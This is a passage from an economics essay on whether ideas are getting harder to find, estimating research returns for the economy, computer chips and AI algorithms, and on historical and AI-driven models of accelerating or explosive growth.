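Some studies measure ideas by counting patents, which may also be unreliable. Almeida and colleagues describe a study by Ang and Madsen of 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, which estimated φ at 0.98. This means that β is only 0.02, almost exactly what the product-based models assume. But according to Herzer, the American stock of patents grew so fast between 1980 and 2014 that output per worker should have grown by 4.3% a year if patents were a good measure of ideas, when it actually grew by 1.6%.

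Herzer's own tests used TFP and actual researcher counts for the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1980 to 2014. The results strongly favoured Jones's explanation. Kruse-Andersen (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, using American data for 1953–2018. He found evidence against models in which a constant research share sustains growth, and consistent signs that ideas become harder to find.

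Some recent evidence, however, fits the product-based models better. *R&D policy and Schumpeterian growth* reports that tax credits for R&D had a long-lasting effect on growth in American manufacturing, though direct subsidies raised growth only in the short run. The effect of the tax credits could also be a slow level effect.

I think the newer tests make Jones's explanation modestly more likely, but they don't settle the question, because a few decades of data provide little evidence about adjustments that take decades.

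### The knife-edge objection

A separate objection to the product-based models is that they need two exponents to have exact values. Suppose that the number of products is Q = L^κ, where κ (kappa) describes how quickly products multiply as the workforce grows. A general version of the model is then

growth rate of A = δ · s^λ · L^(λ(1−κ)) · A^(−β)

For L and A to drop out, κ must be exactly 1 and β exactly 0. If β is 0 but κ is below 1, the number of researchers per product rises with the population and the strong scale effect returns. If κ is above 1, that number falls and technology growth fades to zero. If β is positive, long-run growth depends on population growth, as in Jones's model. Solow made a similar criticism of related models, in which output becomes infinite in finite time if a parameter is slightly to one side of its required value, and growth peters out if it is slightly to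 the other.

Ha and Howitt replied that exact assumptions make a theory simpler and easier to refute. They argued that Jones's model allows a range of values and can attribute conflicting data to long transitions, while theirs has survived the tests with less flexibility. This is a reasonable defence of testing the theory, but it does not explain why the exponents should have the exact values it assumes. When Ha and Howitt estimated both exponents, the results fell outside the range that Jones's theory allows, though many were imprecise. Several of their estimates of κ were also well above 1, the value that their own theory requires.

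Over a century or so, the values do not have to be exact. Suppose that technology grows by 2% a year, κ is 1 and the research share is constant. With β = 0.1, growth would still be almost 1.7% after 100 years, and the product-based model would be a good approximation. With β = 2, growth would fall to 0.4%. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, has the tentative impression that a good approximation usually requires β to be closer to zero than the evidence warrants. The choice between the explanations therefore depends largely on how big β is.

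### A tenfold rise in research effort

Almeida and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the United States that corresponds to β = 3.1. With λ = 1, r is about 0.32, so if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3% a year.

Now suppose that AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, after which effort grows by 4% a year again. Technology growth jumps to about 13%, falls below 5% within five years and eventually returns to 1.3%. Technology ends up about 2.1 times (10^0.32) as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

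If AI instead makes research effort grow by 25% a year indefinitely, without any initial jump, technology growth rises gradually towards 0.25/3.1, or about 8% a year. The table shows both cases, with the level of technology relative to a path on which nothing had changed.

| Years after the change | Growth after a tenfold jump | Level after a tenfold jump | Growth with effort rising 25% a year | Level with effort rising 25% a year |
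|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1 | 1.3% | 1 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.4 | 3.2% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.8 | 7.8% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 8.1% | 16 |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.1 | 8.1% | no limit |

A one-off jump in the research workforce raises incomes but not the long-run growth rate. A lasting rise in growth requires research effort that keeps growing at a faster rate. For the first six years, however, growth is faster after the one-off jump, so an economist who looked only at those years would mistake the jump for the lasting acceleration.

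The initial rise in growth depends heavily on λ. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that λ = 0.5, and β is 1.55 to keep r the same, growth rises only to 4.1% after the tenfold increase. It then declines more slowly and is still 2.4% after twenty years. Technology again ends up 2.1 times as advanced, so λ affects how quickly the gain arrives but not its eventual size, which r determines.

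The results are very different in the other models. In the early models, the tenfold jump would permanently raise growth to 13%, and the growth rate would then double about every 18 years as effort continued to grow by 4% a year. In the product-based models, growth would stay at 13% if the number of researchers per product remained ten times as high, but would return to 1.3% if the number of products also rose tenfold.

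Human research effort could not keep growing at 25% a year, because it would have to increase 800-fold in 30 years. Machines might sustain that rate for longer. But if effort growth fell back to 4% after, say, 15 years, technology growth would return to 1.3% and the episode would be another level effect.

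## How quickly research runs into diminishing returns

Estimates of r are about 0.32 for the American economy, 1 for AI algorithms and 5 for computer chips. A permanent tenfold rise in research effort would therefore eventually make technology about 2, 10 and 100,000 times as advanced, respectively. Some of this spread is real, but much of it comes from how economists measure technology and what they count as research.

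### Research productivity in the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as growth per unit of research effort:

research productivity = growth rate of A / R

For the whole economy, the growth rate is TFP growth, averaged by decade. Research effort, R, is spending on research divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which turns dollars into a number of researchers. If spending rises sixfold while wages triple, R doubles. This method also counts equipment, so two laboratories with equal budgets have the same R even if one spends half its budget on instruments and the other spends it all on staff.

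American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by almost half. Growth per unit of research effort has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, halving about every 14 years.

This decline implies a value for β in the idea production function. If λ is 1, research productivity equals δ · A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. Technology grew by about 1.65% a year on this measure, which gives β = 5.1/1.65 = 3.1 and r = 1/3.1 = 0.32. Permanently doubling research effort would eventually make technology 25% more advanced than it would otherwise be.

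Simply dividing technology growth by effort growth gives a slightly higher r, 1.65/4.3 = 0.38, because technology growth was falling.

### Research productivity in computer chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. This rate hardly changed, but by 2014 each doubling required 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which gives β = 6.8/35 = 0.2 and r = 5.

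Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is much smaller for chips because it measures the decline per improvement in technology rather than per year. Chip density doubled about 21 times over this period, while American TFP doubled about once. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by 13%, compared with 88% for each doubling of TFP at β = 3.1.

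The value for chips also depends on which research one counts. In an earlier draft of the paper, the number of researchers rose more than 75-fold, which would lower r to about 3.5.

A bigger problem is that transistors per chip and TFP measure different things. Suppose that a hundredfold rise in transistors per chip makes computers only ten times as useful. Usefulness then grows half as fast as the transistor count, so measuring technology by usefulness doubles β and halves r. If usefulness grew by 2.2% a year while transistors per chip grew by 35%, r for chips would be the same as for the whole economy. A high r measured in technical units therefore need not mean that research in that field is unusually good at raising incomes.

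### Crops, medicine and firms

Figures for the whole economy are consistent with both Young's explanation and ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual products, including crops and medicines, where Young's model predicts no decline in research productivity.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
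|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 3.5% |

The corn and soybean figures count only research on improving seeds. Adding research on protecting crops from weeds and pests changes the decline for corn to 6.2% a year. In cancer research, the decline is small if one counts scientific publications as research effort but much larger if one counts clinical trials. The sizes of these declines are uncertain, but research productivity fell in every field in the table.

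Researchers might run out of ways to improve old products while still finding plenty of ways to improve new ones. Data on firms partly account for this, because a firm can move its researchers to new products. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University press release on a draft of the paper, reports that research productivity fell by about 10% a year in publicly traded firms. Firms needed 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier to grow at the same rate. More than 85% of firms had rapidly declining research productivity while spending more on R&D. New firms may still find easier ideas than old ones, which data on established firms would partly miss.

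### Whether ideas are harder to find or researchers get in each other's way

These calculations set λ to 1, so they attribute the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find and none to duplicated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31, almost the same as before. When technology and research effort both follow fairly smooth trends, the data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than they constrain either parameter alone.

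The same work also includes an equation in which ideas never become harder to find, but growth is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If that number rises from one million to 23 million, its logarithm, and therefore growth, rises by only 23%. This resembles the historical record, in which growth barely responded to a huge increase in research. A tenfold increase from one million would permanently raise growth by about a sixth, for example from 1.8% to 2.1%. With a positive β, the increase in growth would be larger at first but temporary. The logarithmic equation does not explain why American TFP growth fell, but a separate cause could have lowered it.

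Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog post on the paper, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. If the benchmark is instead the absolute amount each researcher adds to technology, ideas become harder to find only if β is above 1. Chip researchers, with a β of 0.2, add far more transistors per chip than their predecessors did, while researchers in the economy as a whole, with a β of 3.1, add less to TFP even in absolute terms. By the percentage benchmark, which is the relevant one for growth, ideas are getting harder to find in both of these very different cases.

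### Software and AI algorithms

Software research seems to run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in the economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several ways to estimate the idea production function, from simple ratios of growth rates to Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values. Their estimates of r were near 1 for chess programs and computer vision (software that analyzes images), and 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in simple models of AI that improves itself.

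*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It measures technology by how efficiently algorithms use data or computing power, and research effort by the number of published papers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas. The uncertainty is large. Language models have the highest central estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas include values below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

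The average estimate of λ across the three areas is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2.6. It seems unlikely that researchers help one another that much. The average β is 1.01, so the estimates still imply that ideas in AI become harder to find.

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing spending between 2022 and 2025. Measured as continuous rates, computing grew by 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and staff by 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). They gave computing a weight of about two-thirds, its estimated share of the research budget, so research effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (a factor of 3). Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives r = 0.96, which is below all three central estimates based on papers.

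Cunningham and colleagues also get a value of about 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence for limited computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

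These results depend heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows the value of r that each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
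| Initial training, overall | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the measured progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. A few innovations that work best in large models might also account for much of the gain. If growing computing power made those gains possible, r would be lower without that growth. However, Chan and colleagues note that most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

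### Counting research inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues would need spending shares to add up the different research inputs, but AI companies do not publish them. Total staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, but not all employees are researchers. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products, but this figure leaves out salaries, which are also part of the research budget.

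The work AI systems do is even harder to count. No company has published how much it spends running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this share started near zero, total research effort may have risen only slightly, but if it is already large, older estimates of effort growth are too low.

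Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, also works badly here. Suppose a company spends half its budget on staff and half on computing, and the price of computing halves while wages stay the same. The company can run twice as many experiments with the same budget, but the method shows no increase in research effort. It therefore understates the growth of effort and overstates r. Cunningham and colleagues found no price index suited to AI research that combines wages with falling computing prices.

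Companies also use ideas from outside. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research that produced it. Counting only company staff also leaves out academic research, where Ho and Whitfill think inputs have probably grown more slowly than at companies. If so, including academic research would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

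Because there are errors in both directions, the existing data cannot show whether r for AI algorithms is above or below 1. A value as low as 0.32 looks less likely.

### Other explanations for falling research productivity

Klüppel and Knott argued that Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity badly. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that Klüppel and Knott estimated φ at 1.02 to 1.24, depending on the measure, and λ at −0.10. The corresponding β is between −0.02 and −0.24, so existing ideas make further percentage gains slightly easier. But the negative λ means that a 10% increase in research effort would reduce the number of new ideas by about 1%. Klüppel and Knott blame poor organisation of R&D.

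Their parameters can still produce fairly steady growth. If they apply to the whole economy, and research effort grows by 4.3% a year and technology by 1.65%, growth would decline very slowly, at most from 2% to 1.5% over seventy years. The historical trend therefore cannot rule out these values, but other evidence makes a negative λ hard to accept. For example, R&D tax credits raised growth in American manufacturing for a long time. If more research produced fewer ideas, they should have lowered it.

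Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that patents per unit of R&D have risen in American firms. Faster patent growth in a firm still goes with about as much extra productivity growth as before, but firms' average growth after accounting for their patents has declined.

Suppose research adds one percentage point to a firm's growth and everything else adds two. If everything else later adds only one point, total growth falls by a third. Bloom and colleagues' method would count this as a fall in research productivity, even though research contributes as much as before.

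Patents may cover smaller ideas than they used to. The steady relationship between patents and productivity is evidence against this, but firms may patent for many reasons, and Herzer's figures suggest that the American patent stock has grown too fast to be a good measure of ideas. Even if the number of patents per researcher stayed constant, growth would become harder to sustain. If each researcher adds one patent a year, a fixed number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to the stock each year, which corresponds to a β of 1.

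*Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, an older study of patents from OECD countries, does support a β of 0. It found that research produced more patents in proportion to the existing stock of ideas, as in Romer's model. However, the result is about patents, so the same doubts about patents as a measure of ideas apply.

Fort and colleagues' explanation would change the estimate for the whole economy less than their title suggests. Even if the decline in TFP growth had nothing to do with research, research effort still rose 23-fold without raising growth. Removing the decline lowers β from 3.1 to 2.6 and raises r from 0.32 to 0.38. r could be much higher only if other causes, like the offsets Jones considered, had hidden a large acceleration. Slower growth for other reasons also can't explain the results for chips, because the measure of progress there is the number of transistors.

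Ekerdt and Wu (2025) attribute part of the measured decline in research productivity to a fall in researchers' average ability. If the people best suited to research enter it first, average ability falls as the research workforce grows. In that case, research effort, adjusted for ability, has grown less than spending suggests, and its productivity has fallen less than measured.

If researchers' average ability had fallen by 1% a year, effective research effort would have grown by 3.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and r would be 0.40. For the economy's r to be 1, ability would have to have fallen by about 3.5% a year, which would make the average researcher today only a twelfth as able as one in the 1930s. Falling ability could therefore explain part of the decline, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

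### Human estimates and machine researchers

The falling ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe would not affect AI systems, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. If falling ability accounts for some of the measured decline, estimates from human research understate r for AI. But copies also make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams that make the same discovery add little more than one team would. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

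AI's advantages in coordination could partly make up for this. New copies don't need years of education, and they can share code and experimental results immediately. Developers might also learn to make copies that think more differently from one another than people do. These differences mostly affect λ, which depends on how researchers work together. β depends more on the subject they study, so an estimate from human research is more likely to apply to AI research. Even β might change, though, if new ideas are hard to find partly because people need time to learn the old ones.

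The equation may fail when the number of researchers grows very fast. With a fixed positive λ, it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in that time, because they must find, install and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by the technology for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. Historical data provide little evidence about the second limit because human research effort grew by only a few per cent a year.

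Machine researchers would also need equipment. The estimate of 0.32 for the American economy comes from a period when spending on staff and equipment grew together, so it may not apply if only the number of researchers rises. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (2023), Growiec, McAdam and Mućk used American patents from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how easily research equipment and research labour can replace each other. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7–0.8, which means both are essential.

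The main equipment in AI research is computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research effort and its quantity stays fixed, only a third of the measured returns remain. Their central estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 0.32. This assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much they can make up for, using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but their two models produced conflicting results.

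Trammell suggests an experiment that could directly measure how much AI agents duplicate one another's research. Groups of different sizes would work for a fixed time on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly repeat others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

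## When growth did accelerate

The richest economies have sustained growth of 2% a year for only about 150 years. Over the preceding millennia, the world economy tended to grow faster as it became larger. Roodman (2020) compiled estimates of world output and population in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which imply the following average growth rates.

| Period | Output growth per year | Population growth per year | Time for output to double |
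|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.12% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.27% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 49 years |
| 1913–2000 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 23 years |

Until 1820, most of this growth was population growth. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, rose from $400 to only about $700 in almost 12,000 years. It then grew by 0.8% a year until 1913 and by 1.6% a year from then until 2000. The faster growth of the 20th century is consistent with the steady American record, because world output also rises when the population grows faster and when poorer countries catch up.

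### The loop between people and ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people.

The link from output to population comes from Malthus. Suppose land is fixed, p is the population and γ (gamma) is land's share of output. Income per person is then proportional to A · p^(−γ), so it falls as more people share the same land. Whenever technology (A) improves, the population grows until income returns to the level where births just balance deaths. A · p^(−γ) therefore stays constant, so A is proportional to p^γ. If γ is one third, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people at the same low income.

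In the simplest version of Kremer's model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something and ideas don't become harder to find. Technology and population then both grow at rates proportional to the size of the population. These growth rates double whenever the population doubles, whereas under exponential growth they would stay constant.

The result can survive when ideas do become harder to find. If research effort is proportional to population, the idea production function gives

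growth rate of A = δ · p^λ · A^(−β)

Replacing A with p^γ, and leaving out constants, gives

growth rate of p ∝ p^(λ − βγ)

Growth accelerates as long as λ is greater than βγ, or equivalently, r is greater than γ. For example, suppose λ and β are both 1 and γ is one third. Doubling technology halves the growth that a given population can sustain, but it also multiplies the population by eight, so growth becomes four times as fast.

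If β is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the modern American economy, whether growth accelerates depends on land's share. At one third, the exponent is almost zero and growth would not have accelerated. But Kremer considers one third a generous estimate. When he adds capital to the model, he uses 0.1 as an example, which makes the exponent 0.69. Growth can therefore accelerate strongly despite fairly steep diminishing returns to research, provided that population responds to output.

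Technology might instead have accelerated because existing technology made further advances easier, regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that this would require a β of about −3 to match the population record, meaning that technology's growth rate would rise with roughly the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

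### A million years of population data

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BCE, when there were perhaps 125,000 early humans. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2% a year. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.5 percentage points higher. Kremer's estimates of the exponent in the last equation ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to population.

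He also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
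|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The regions' technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order.

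This comparison is useful because, unlike the world totals, it doesn't rely on two quantities that both rose over time. But it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, plants and animals. Kremer's simple model fits the numbers only loosely. When he set it to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicted about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas. That match also required assuming that people were over six times as inventive as the world population data suggest.

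### A smooth trend or a few jumps

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and extended it to the point where population became infinite. They gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Roodman applied a more careful version of the method to world output. In his model, the growth rate rises with the level of output, but random shocks such as plagues and wars can speed growth up or set it back for centuries. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimated that the growth rate is proportional to output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises it by about 46%. When the model is extended into the future, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. Other choices of data moved the median to between 2041 and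 2073.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman also tested how well the model predicted output using only earlier data. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given the earlier data, while output since 1990 has been surprisingly low. So growth was faster than the trend during the Industrial Revolution and has recently been slower and steadier than the trend implies.

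Roodman interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either take off, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He does not expect infinite output. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, output rose steeply and then crashed.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson proposed that growth accelerates in jumps. In his 2000 revision, the world economy passed through three modes, each with a constant growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. This model fitted his data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best smoothly accelerating curve. If the next jump resembled the previous ones, output would double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson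 says the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

The caution is justified, because the forecast depends on very few past jumps. The industrial mode has also not fully appeared. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson attributed the gap to a slow transition from farming to industry, but this explanation makes the model hard to test.

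Both approaches rely on ancient data that are partly guesswork. One set of Roodman's error margins is ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Historians have often copied or adjusted one another's population estimates, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. Income data are even scarcer. Roodman assumed that everyone lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and filled most gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. For most of history, his output series is therefore derived from population estimates.

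Errors of this size cannot account for the whole acceleration. When Roodman raised or lowered all the figures by their error margins, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The errors matter much more when judging whether growth rose smoothly. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether growth really rose in proportion to output before the 20th century. The Industrial Revolution may have been a single event with its own causes, in which case there would be no trend to extend.

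Roodman's own figures give some support to this view. Output in the year 1 was 3.5 times as high as in 1000 BCE, but it grew only a third as fast over the next thousand years as it had over the previous thousand. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that with such poor data complicated mathematics may not add much. But he pointed out that growth need not be exactly proportional to output for the curve to reach infinity, and that a history of jumps doesn't rule out another one.

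Fitted curves are therefore weak evidence about the date or speed of any future acceleration. Kremer's loop is more useful for thinking about AI because it gives a reason why growth accelerated, and so why the acceleration might have stopped.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

Kremer's loop requires people to have more surviving children when output rises, but as societies get richer, people eventually have fewer. Higher wages increase the income that parents give up to care for children, and parents may prefer to have fewer children and educate them for longer. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

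Kremer showed that the loop itself can lead to this outcome. A human population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves faster than the population can keep up with, income per person starts to rise. At first higher incomes raise population growth further, but beyond a certain level they reduce it.

Growth can stop accelerating without a change in the idea production function. Before the demographic transition, better technology raised output, which supported a larger population and more research effort. Afterwards, extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth in technology could settle at r times the growth rate of research effort, as in Jones's model. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) dates the break to about 1880, shortly before growth in the richest economies stopped rising.

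Roodman finds the steadiness since then harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. In Jones's accounting, longer education and a rising share of workers in research made up for slower population growth. This explanation fits the data since 1950, but it means several changing influences happened to add up to a nearly constant rate of income growth.

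### AI workers in place of people

Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. Extra output no longer leads to more people, but companies could spend it on chips and electricity to run more AI workers. If these could replace people in producing goods and in research, more ideas would lead to more output, more AI workers and then more ideas. The loop could also run much faster than before, because adding an AI worker wouldn't take the twenty years needed to raise a person.

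Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the same argument and calculate that the loop could produce accelerating growth even with an r of 0.32. They also argue that AI could raise growth a great deal without any new ideas. They put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of the human brain's computing power. If such a worker were as productive as the average American, an economy that invested at least 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by building more workers and machines. The growth rate would be constant, so this would be a growth effect. This scenario also requires software as efficient as the brain, and the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain.

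Third, they argue that automating many jobs within a few years would cause output to surge. They acknowledge that the surge could be temporary, in which case it would be a level effect.

Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, counts any growth in world output above 30% a year as explosive, so their probabilities of explosive growth cover short surges and constant fast growth as well as growth that keeps accelerating.

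According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu considered the odds "about even" that widespread automation and then explosive growth would happen by 2100. They were considerably more confident than Davidson, since their estimate also allows for the chance that the necessary AI never arrives.

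Davidson considered the objections that growth of 30% a year is far outside historical experience and that a few tasks machines cannot do might hold back the rest of the economy. He also cited a survey in which every expert was 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, but the survey did not mention advanced AI or the long-run acceleration, and few of the experts specialised in such forecasts. Davidson thought stagnation was highly plausible too, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers if AI did not replace them.

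Erdil and Besiroglu took regulation more seriously than most other objections, but doubted governments could coordinate worldwide for long enough to stop such growth. They also thought land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand quickly might limit growth, though they found critics rarely calculated what the limit would be.

History only partly supports the argument. A feedback loop between output and the number of people looking for ideas probably overcame diminishing returns for thousands of years, but it raised growth only from thousandths of a per cent to a few per cent a year. In Roodman's series, world output has not grown much faster than 5% a year in any decade since 1950. The old loop also did not depend on machines that could do nearly everything people can.

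All three authors have since studied the narrower question of how fast AI research runs into diminishing returns. Their central estimates of r are near or slightly above 1, which suggests that a feedback loop within AI research is possible but uncertain. They do not update the earlier probabilities for the world economy.

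## How automating research could make growth accelerate

Davidson's case for explosive growth rests on a loop in which output pays for AI workers, which find new ideas that raise output. AI would have to do enough of the research for this loop to overcome diminishing returns. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017; final version 2019) works out the condition for an economy with a single kind of technology. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have since added AI software and computer chips to the analysis, which considerably lowers the required share.

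### Machines in the idea production function

Aghion and his co-authors treat research as a set of tasks, such as ordering supplies, sequencing genomes and solving equations. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, so that more of one task can partly make up for less of another. Research effort is then

R = K^f · P^(1−f)

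where K is capital and P is the number of human researchers. With f = 0.3, doubling the number of machines raises research effort by 23% even if nobody new joins.

The number of machines grows with output, unlike the number of people. If an economy invests a constant share of its output, its stock of machines will eventually grow as fast as output does.

To see whether this loop can sustain itself, follow a 1% improvement in technology around it. Output rises by 1% at first. Once people have invested part of the extra output, it is up by 1/(1−α) per cent, where α is capital's share of output. If labour's share is 0.6, that is 1.67%, and the capital stock has grown by the same percentage. Research effort rises by f times as much, and technology eventually rises by r times the increase in research effort. The original 1% has led to a further improvement of

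r · f / (1 − α) per cent

If this number is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and growth is explosive. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the loop only amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere.

In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) calls this number the loop gain. Trammell had found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct but complicated one. Jones then obtained a simpler proof from an AI model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The new proof also shows that depreciation, the wear and tear on machines, does not change the threshold. Depreciation removes a fixed percentage of the capital stock each year, and above the threshold the feedback eventually outgrows any fixed percentage.

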